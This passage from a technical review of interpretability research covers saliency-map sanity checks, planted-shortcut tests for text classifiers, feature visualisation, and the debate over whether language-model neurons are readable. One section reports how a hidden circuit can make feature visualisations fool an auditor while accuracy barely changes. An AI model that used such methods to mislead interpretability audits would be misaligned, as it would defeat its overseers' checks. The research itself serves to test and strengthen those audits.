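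Sundararajan and colleagues relied on properties like this because they could find no experiment that separated a faulty method from a faulty model. Altering the pixels that a map marks as important may lower the score simply because the network was never trained on such damaged images. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four replacements. But the 2017 argument assumes that a baseline has already been chosen, and choosing one is one of the main difficulties with text.

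### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a way to test saliency maps without knowing what the correct map looks like. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the weights change. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end. At each stage they compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation and two measures of image similarity. In a second test, they trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared the resulting maps with those of normally trained networks.

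Plain gradient maps changed substantially and so passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps for an image of a bird hardly changed even when every weight was random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute values reflected this. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline persists because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). With a black baseline, that factor is the image itself, which shows through whatever the gradients are. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left the factor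 out, the image maps from integrated gradients responded to randomisation.

Later results also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer, one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, which looks like a clear failure. But the overlap between the top tenth of patches before and after was 0.109, about what chance would give. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a case where rank correlation stayed near 1.00 while a measure of structural similarity fell to about 0.5. A map that stays the same after randomisation shows that something is wrong with the method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both of the 2018 tests and still be uninformative.

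### Words instead of pixels

A researcher can compute the gradient of a language model's output with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. This gives a vector for each token, but a saliency map needs one number per token. The usual choices are the gradient's length, the mean of its components, or its dot product with the embedding (gradient × input). The gradient also measures the effect of small changes to the embedding, and a slightly changed embedding does not correspond to a word.

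The choice of baseline is also less clear for text than for images. A black image is a valid image with nothing in it. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an embedding of all zeros, though they acknowledged that it is not a valid input. They argued that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Other candidates are the embedding of the padding token, which fills out short texts, and, for BERT (a language transformer that Google released in 2018), the embedding of the mask token, which marks a hidden word.

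Saliency maps are also harder to check by eye on text than on images. When a heatmap of a skin photograph highlights a doctor's pen mark, anyone can see that the classifier has learned the wrong thing. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four saliency methods on the same film review and BERT classifier. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the review, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A reader cannot tell which method is right, because a classifier might well have learned to rely on an actor's name.

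### Planting the answer

Bastings and colleagues therefore built models for which they knew which tokens mattered. They took three English datasets (short film-review sentences, full-length film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not) and enlarged each by 20 per cent with examples in which invented tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. The two harder versions used a pair of tokens. In one, a token counted only when the other was present, and in the other, the order of the two tokens determined the label.

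They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on the mixture. On test examples that all contained the shortcut, these models were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, while models trained without it scored 50 per cent, so the models trained on the mixture must have relied on the planted tokens. In the table below, precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranked at the top, given as a range over the three datasets. LIME, in the last row, masks random words in thousands of copies of the text and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, without using gradients.

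| Precision | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of vector | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of components | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
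| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.28–0.79 | 0.14–0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

Gradient × input found the single planted token every time in the LSTM and at most 59 per cent of the time in BERT. The length of the gradient was the best method for BERT, but it was one of the worst for the LSTM when there were two planted tokens. Someone who chose a method by testing on the LSTM would have picked the wrong one for BERT, even though the task, texts and shortcut were the same. The LSTM results also show that a method that works with one planted token may fail with two.

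Small implementation choices mattered as much as the choice of method. Using the mean of the gradient's components instead of its length cut the precision for BERT by more than half. For full-length reviews with one planted token, integrated gradients on BERT scored 0.59 with the zero baseline, 0.99 with the mask token and 0.28 with padding. Completeness holds for all three baselines, so checking it could not have shown which to avoid.

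Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences in the table mean little. The planted tokens are unusually easy to find, because each one determines the label alone or together with one other token. Methods that find them may still miss the cues spread across many words in ordinary text.

### Attribution in large language models

A classifier gives one label, whereas a chat model writes hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The researcher has to decide which output to attribute and how to combine the maps. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can accumulate over generation steps when researchers apply methods developed for images. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) similarly cautions that, for long chains of reasoning, saliency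 scores are often noisy and usually concern a single prediction.

Researchers have responded with new methods. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links attributions across the generated reasoning into a graph. On the open-weight models Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the graphs outperformed ordinary attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient methods that use the model's whole distribution over the next token. Two of these beat the established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

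Both comparisons work by removing text. In a deletion test, the researcher removes the passages that a method ranks highest and measures how far the probability of the original output falls. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses deletion and a sufficiency test, which keeps only the top-ranked tokens, on six models but only seven prompts. These tests measure a real effect on the model being tested, which is clearly better than judging maps by eye. But the objection from 2017 still applies, since a text with passages missing may be unlike anything in the training data. The tests also rank methods against one another without setting a threshold for an adequate method.

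The gradient calculation still works on a large language model, and its mathematical guarantees still hold, but researchers had to rebuild the methods for scoring tokens, choosing a baseline and handling generated text. Results from image classifiers are very weak evidence that saliency maps will work on a large language model, because results did not carry over even from one small text classifier to another. A developer who wants to check saliency maps against a known answer can fine-tune a copy of the new model on planted shortcuts, although the result will strictly apply only to the copy.

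### Drawing what excites a unit

Each adjustment to the image in feature visualisation is a small step along a gradient:

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

where f(x) is the unit's activation and η is the step size. This works on images because a slightly altered image is still an image.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether a unit's feature visualisation reflects how the unit responds to real photographs. They first showed that the two can be completely unrelated. They added a circuit of six units to an image classifier, including one that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images produced during optimisation. The circuit's output unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation showed a doughnut. With copies of this circuit, they could change the visualisations for the whole last layer while accuracy fell only from 69.1 to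 68.7 per cent. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer yield nearly the same visualisation, with no loss of accuracy. Whoever builds a model could therefore fool an auditor who relies on feature visualisation.

They also tested an unmodified network. If the picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do throughout the network. In the first two thirds of the layers, a class's picture and its photographs produced activations about as different as those produced by photographs of two unrelated classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

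A mathematical argument supports the same conclusion. Optimisation finds, at best, the input at which a function is highest, which reveals little about its value elsewhere. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the highest and lowest points guarantees no better prediction elsewhere than always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest values. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be more predictable. Still, Geirhos and colleagues seem right to advise using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

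### From pixels to prompts

Both methods rely on small changes to the input, which are difficult to make in text. A pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there are no words between "green" and "red". Researchers can adjust the embeddings instead, but the results may be far from the embedding of any real token.

In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) fed BERT a weighted mixture of tokens at each position, then gradually forced each mixture towards a single token. They started from sentences that already activated the chosen neuron, so they expected to increase the activation. One run raised it from 0.0436 to 0.0570 with a sentence of gibberish, but they could not do this consistently. In one failed run, the word that would have activated the neuron most was "hands", but the process had almost eliminated it early on and ended with three word fragments that had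 little effect. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but only weakly to the words with the most similar embeddings, so gradients were little help in finding "for". The same technique was fairly good at reconstructing a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, so the code was not simply broken. Targeting single neurons may have been part of the problem, since Baeumel and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, concluded that BERT's single neurons do not represent clear-cut words.

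Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, gave up on gradual change. Their search always works with real prompts. It uses gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on each candidate prompt and keeps the best. For a prompt t, it maximises

f(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of t)

where the cross-entropy measures how unlikely the model finds each token. A larger λ favours more natural text, and the search tries eight values at once.

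One test of feature visualisation on text searched for prompts that strongly activate individual neurons in Pythia-12B, an open language model. One neuron responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", which would take a very large corpus to discover. For equally natural text, the search reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of ordinary text. But 60 runs from different starting points reached maximum activations anywhere from 2.4 to 10.2, and at activations below about 5 the neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts, so a single run could easily have given the wrong idea of what the neuron does.

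Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, still describe feature visualisation as underexplored for language models. They compared four search methods on 486 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. Their own method builds a prompt token by token, then refines it by swapping tokens. It reached a higher activation than the 2024 method on 78.6 per cent of the features. They found gradients to be a poor guide for choosing swaps, with replacements near the top of the gradient's shortlist hardly more likely to help than those further down, though the biggest gains clustered near the top. Penalising unnatural text made the search worse and did not make the prompts easier to understand.

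Feature visualisation on text still searches for inputs that strongly activate a chosen unit, but researchers had to replace the optimiser used for images. Results from image models couldn't show that the new search would work, so Cardoso and colleagues tested it separately. They compared its activations with those of the best examples from a corpus, and three people rated how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed the expected pattern. Prompts with higher activations tended to be rated clearer. However, one rater was an author, and all three could see the authors' explanations of the features, whereas in real use nobody knows in advance what a feature responds to.

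Neither measure shows whether the model processes an optimised prompt as it processes ordinary text, a check that feature visualisation failed on images. This check requires units whose meaning is already known, such as an image classifier's output units, which each correspond to a class. A language model's output units each correspond to a token, and Thompson and colleagues have optimised prompts for some of them. For example, the prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" makes "dog" the most likely next token. A researcher could compare the activations this prompt produces at each layer with those produced by ordinary sentences that lead to the same word.

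## Do neuron, feature and circuit analyses carry over from vision?

Each output unit of an image classifier stands for a known class. Nobody assigns meanings to the neurons in between, but researchers found that many of them respond to recognisable things, such as curves and dog heads. They then tried to interpret individual neurons in language models, decided around 2023 that this did not work, and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In late 2026, researchers at two companies reported that interpreting neurons in language models works much better than the field had believed. The first attempt may have failed because language models differ from image classifiers, or because researchers were misreading the neurons.

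### Named neurons in image classifiers

Bau and colleagues automated the search for meaningful neurons in 2017 with a method called Network Dissection. They used images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit of a convolutional network, they marked the areas where the unit was unusually active and compared them with the outlines for every concept:

IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

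A unit counted as a lamp detector if its active areas overlapped enough with the outlines of lamps, as measured by intersection over union (IoU). *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, credits this work with laying a foundation for the study of single neurons but calls the method labour-intensive. The method also cannot label a unit that responds to something nobody has outlined.

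Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's axes, a control that later debates often lacked. The rotation replaced each neuron with a weighted mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The mixtures carried the same information, since the next layer could undo the rotation, but far fewer of them matched a concept. So in those networks, single neurons were a better place to look for concepts than arbitrary directions.

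The most thorough study of this kind examined InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. In 2020 and 2021, a group at OpenAI that included Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah described a family of neurons that each detect curves at a different orientation. They drew artificial curves of many orientations and radii, recorded how strongly each neuron responded, and plotted the results as tuning curves. They also traced the weights leading into the neurons, then built an artificial version of the circuit with weights they wrote by hand.

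Testing with drawn curves comes close to calibration in the strict sense, because the experimenter knows each curve's orientation and radius exactly, but few concepts are as easy to draw.

The findings also depend on running exactly the same network. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) compared the original model with a version that other programmers had moved to newer software. Small differences in one normalisation layer changed the model's behaviour significantly, and Gorton corrected them before comparing any neurons.

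### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the vision model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seem unrelated. Anthropic (2023) compared it with a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. Suppose that two neurons have to represent three concepts. The network can use three directions, 120 degrees apart:

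d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the activations by that concept's direction and treats negative results as zero. If only the first concept is present, its check gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which becomes 0. If two concepts are present, their checks each give only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well if concepts rarely occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for very many directions that barely interfere.

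Neither neuron in this example has a single meaning. The first is positive for concept 1 and negative for concepts 2 and 3. The second is positive for concept 2 and negative for concept 3. If real networks work this way, we learn little from the list of things that activate a neuron, because the network could have represented the same concepts across its neurons in many other ways.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the proposed remedy, since they are designed to recover the directions themselves. Two results from 2023 strengthened the case for them. Anthropic scored neurons in a one-layer language model on a rubric with a maximum of 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Cammarata's project on automated explanations found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. By May 2024, *Scaling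 Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had extended SAEs from Anthropic's one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet.

### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata (2026) now disputes both the explanation and the remedy. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its founding examples.

One was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to extract. When Cammarata re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's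 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report. Drawn V shapes could test that explanation, just as drawn curves tested the curve detectors.

His main evidence comes from retraining the network. In the original InceptionV1, he and his colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. After he made now-standard architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, he judged 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars of every kind, while the large versions had separate neurons for particular cars. Superposition predicts that the small versions, being short of neurons, would instead combine unrelated concepts.

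When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its late layers were still messy, so better tools alone cannot explain the difference. For image classifiers, the problem was at least partly in the model. The percentage depends on what he counts as easily interpretable, but a slightly looser standard would not explain a change from almost none to almost all.

### Neurons in current language models

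Most current language models use a gated neuron, which takes two readings of its input x and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU(g·x) is close to zero when g·x is well below zero and close to g·x when g·x is large and positive. This factor therefore acts as a gate, and when the gate is open, the sign of u·x determines whether the activation a is positive or negative. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a vector learned in training. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles and examines them separately, because they change the residual stream in opposite directions.

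He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for much larger models such as Kimi K3. The offshoots often appear during training, as a neuron starts responding to neighbouring cases. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

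The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against taking it as precise. It depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which one auditor would call related and another would count as separate functions. In a smaller set that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

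The same difficulty appeared a year earlier in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025). The paper describes a neuron that responds to "airplane" and "airport", in both images and text, and classes it as having one meaning. It also notes that the distinction between one meaning and several is sometimes unclear, because a broader concept can cover several narrower ones.

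Separating the poles can explain only part of the change since 2023. In the two-neuron example above, it gives the second neuron two clean meanings but leaves the first neuron's negative side mixed. The neurons in the one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023 had no negative activations, so mixing between the poles can't explain their low scores.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests the claim on another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only some of the neurons. The researchers first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced what drives each neuron and how later components use its output, and grouped its firings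 by function. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the others, though they acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and checked the descriptions in three ways. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a replacement could repair. Finally, they used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

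The repair test is the most informative because it measures how much of the neuron's effect on the model the description captures. Telling relevant passages from random ones is much easier, and a vague description might be enough to do it. All three tests favour strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe. Strong activations also matter most to the model, but a rare dangerous behaviour might still depend on weak ones.

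### Looking at what a neuron writes

Earlier studies mostly examined what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what the neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron's output makes the token "John" more likely (the tool is called John the Ripper), which links two prompts with no other obvious connection. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

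Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to translate a neuron's output vector into words. It estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the model's later output, by averaging derivatives over many token positions. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

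The J-lens is also a source of error. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy slopes, which corrupt the average, and they propose a version that mostly discards these slopes. The 1 per cent figure concerns only two concepts in a single firing, so a neuron that contributes different concepts on different occasions would not raise it. Whether John the Ripper and John the Evangelist count as one concept depends on the purpose. They do for predicting the next token, but a monitor that used this neuron to detect hacking would raise false alarms on text about the Evangelist.

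The John neuron is the clearest evidence that some of the earlier failure came from how researchers interpreted neurons. The model and the neuron stayed the same, but what had looked like an arbitrary mixture made sense once researchers examined the neuron's output. Cammarata found a similar error with the Titanic neuron. Some of its "unrelated jobs" were cases where the next word was "boat", which his tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

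It is harder to say how much of the failure this explains, because researchers changed the models, the tools and the standard for "one job" over the same period, between 2023 and 2026. Running the new methods on the old one-layer model and applying the old rubric to a current model would help separate the effects of these changes.

### Objections to the neuron findings

According to the same news report, which draws on coverage by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings. Potts's criticism is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have published their measurements. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because a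 researcher could name nearly every neuron in a model and still not know how they combine to produce a plan or a lie.

A more specific challenge concerns size. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures all come from one model. The post measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token if its loss is to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models, which send every token through all their neurons, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rises:

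| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure also looks less impressive once it includes the shared expert, a block of neurons that every token passes through and that Goodfire left untouched. The share of active neurons the model keeps then rises from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12 per cent is enough.

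These findings suggest that the amount to be read grows with the model, even if every part is readable. They don't show that individual neurons are polysemantic, since a model could use 286,000 neurons for one token and each could have a clear meaning. For a single behaviour the task may be much smaller. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do, and traces circuits of about a hundred neurons. The LessWrong post describes a planned labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure.

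Readable neurons also may not be the best tool for a task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. They require no training or labels, which could help when nobody has yet fitted a probe to a new model.

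### Sparse autoencoders return to images

While researchers were using SAEs in place of neurons to study language models, Gorton took the method back to the vision model InceptionV1. She trained SAEs on five early layers and tested the features with the drawn curves the OpenAI group had used. Some features matched known curve neurons, and others filled gaps in the family by responding to orientations that no neuron covered. A neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton trained further SAEs with a stronger penalty on active features, the feature for both orientations weakened and the two single-orientation features grew stronger.

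The new curve detectors may have a simpler explanation than superposition. If two neurons respond most strongly to neighbouring orientations, a curve oriented halfway between them will partly activate both, and an SAE may learn a separate feature for that combination. The two neurons would then together represent a continuous range of orientations without also representing an unrelated concept. The double-curve neuron is harder to explain this way. Gorton presents her results as examples and does not estimate how common they are, so they do not settle the dispute with Cammarata, whose strongest evidence concerns the last layer.

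InceptionV1 splits its middle layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton had expected each feature to stay within one branch, but when she trained an SAE on a whole layer, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weights in the branch she examined, and many features seemed to be spread over several branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of features spread across layers. An SAE trained on one branch would miss part of any feature that extends beyond it.

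Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on vision transformers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, they trained SAEs on every layer of three models. One had been trained to classify labelled images, CLIP to match images with captions, and DINOv2 on images alone. The researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated a random mixture of neurons and SAE features without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features more interpretable than the neurons at every layer. The researchers then labelled about 6,600 features by hand.

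They also traced circuits, using the faithfulness score

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the correct class, G is the whole network, C is the circuit alone and ∅ is an empty circuit. A score of 100 per cent means that the circuit reproduces the full preference. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes.

| Faithfulness (%) | Classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
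|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen at random | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Neurons, method from earlier work | 23.0 | 25.8 | 29.2 |
| Neurons, adapted method | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| SAE features chosen at random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| SAE features, method from earlier work | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| SAE features, adapted method | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The earlier method had worked on language models, but in the classifier it picked neurons no better than chance. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and correcting them produced most of the improvement. Here too, part of the neurons' apparent failure to explain the model came from the method used to pick them.

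Even after the correction, SAE features did much better than neurons. This seems to contradict the Goodfire findings, but the two groups appear to mean different things by "neuron". Tigges and colleagues study the units inside an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. For Kim and colleagues, a "neuron" is presumably one coordinate of the residual-stream vector. No nonlinear function acts on those coordinates separately, so there is less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning. SAE features could easily be better than residual-stream coordinates but no better than MLP neurons.

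Studies of images have at least tested a measure of how clean a feature is. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each unit by how similar the images that activate it are, then asks people which of two units' sets of images looks more alike. Over 1,000 questions, people agreed with the score 93.5 per cent of the time when the two units' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7 per cent of the time when they differed by less than 0.1. The score can therefore separate clean units from messy ones, but small differences in it mean almost nothing. A similar comparison with human judgements would make the 90 per cent estimate for language models much easier to interpret.

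### Reading images with labels made for text

An SAE trained on images still needs someone to label its features, and it can be hard to tell whether a feature means "dog", a particular breed or something the dog is doing. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by reusing an SAE whose features researchers have already labelled on text. Their method, VISTA, applies to models in which a vision encoder turns an image into tokens and a projector, a single matrix, converts these into vectors that a language model can take in alongside words. VISTA trains only the projector, by minimising

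L = L_CE + L_SAE

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the correct caption or answer. The second is the text SAE's squared error in reconstructing the image tokens inside the language model. The projector therefore learns to map images to representations that the text SAE can reconstruct.

Kravets and colleagues checked the labels by having another language model judge whether the most active text features matched something in the picture. VISTA roughly tripled the rate of matches. They also subtracted the direction for one object from the tokens that covered it, or added the direction for another. A model shown a running dog could then describe a running cat. VISTA improved object removal by 35 per cent and replacement by 47 per cent over the best methods that worked on the vision side alone. The extra constraint slightly reduced general performance in the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B,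 but improved most benchmark results for Llama-3.1-8B.

This resembles forward standardization in chemistry, where the chemist keeps the calibration and converts the new spectra to fit it. But the chemist converts a spectrum after the instrument has recorded it, whereas VISTA changes what the language model receives. Its success therefore does not show that a text SAE works on images in a model someone else has trained in the ordinary way. Without the constraint, image tokens fit the text SAEs in the later layers of Gemma but never in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer would have to test each model, or train it to fit the tool from the start.

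### Separating architecture from everything else

InceptionV1 and Qwen3-32B differ in at least four ways: architecture (convolutional network versus transformer), training data (photographs versus text), training goal (choosing among a thousand classes versus predicting the next token) and size (about 7 million versus 32 billion parameters). If a tool works on InceptionV1 but fails on Qwen3-32B, any of these differences could be the cause. Comparisons among image models hold some of them constant.

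| Comparison | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original and improved InceptionV1 (Cammarata) | details of the architecture | readable neurons in the last layer rise from almost none to 99–100% |
| Improved InceptionV1 at different sizes (Cammarata) | size | neurons stay readable but cover broader concepts in small versions |
| InceptionV1 and a vision transformer classifier (Kim and colleagues) | architecture and size | both have curve detectors |
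| Three vision transformers (Kim and colleagues) | training goal and training images | faithfulness of neuron circuits ranges from 32 to 61% |

The third comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of moving from convolutional networks to transformers. Kim and colleagues plotted tuning curves for features in the transformer's second layer and found that each responded to curves at a particular angle and together they covered the full circle. The concept of a curve detector and the tuning-curve test both carried over, although the units were now SAE features instead of neurons. The new architecture did affect other features. One early feature responds to an L-shaped corner when the corner lines up with the transformer's grid of image patches, but not when it is split between patches. Someone who tested that feature with corners in only one position could wrongly conclude that it detects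 all such corners or none.

Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work to describe vision transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks. Their own experiments don't include a convolutional network, so they cannot show how large the difference is or whether architecture causes it. The result could also depend on which version of InceptionV1 the transformer is compared with, because Cammarata's retraining made the last layer readable while keeping the network convolutional.

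The training goal can matter a great deal even when the basic architecture stays the same. Kravets and colleagues connected three vision transformers to the same language model and checked whether the image token that most strongly activated a labelled feature lay on the right object. It did so 92.7 per cent of the time with DINOv2, 70.2 per cent with I-JEPA (which learns by predicting missing parts of an image's representation) and 20.1 per cent with CLIP. They attribute CLIP's low score to its training, which rewards summarising the whole image and does little to reward tracking where things are.

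Comparisons among image models can't show how switching from images to text affects interpretability. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, argues that the data a model has to handle helps determine how hard the model is to interpret. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the neuron findings apply to those companies' unpublished architectures, though its author expects at least some of the work to carry over. To separate the effects of data and architecture, researchers would need to train one transformer on images and another on text, with the same architecture, parameter count and next-token objective, then have people rate how interpretable the MLP neurons are without knowing which model they came from.

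## Can a fitted map carry a tool between language models?

Any two language models can process the same text, so ordinary prompts can serve as transfer samples. A developer runs the prompts through both models, fits a linear map between the two sets of activations and uses the map to convert a tool built on one model for use on the other. This is the closest counterpart in interpretability to direct standardization, which converts one spectrometer's spectra into another's. For simple linear tools in open-weight models, the converted tool can work about as well as one rebuilt on the second model, provided the prompts used to fit the map resemble those the tool will be used on.

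### Probes and steering vectors need different maps

Call the model in which researchers built the tool the source, and the model to which they move it the target. Write each model's activations for a prompt as a row of numbers, h₁ for the source and h₂ for the target. There are two maps to fit:

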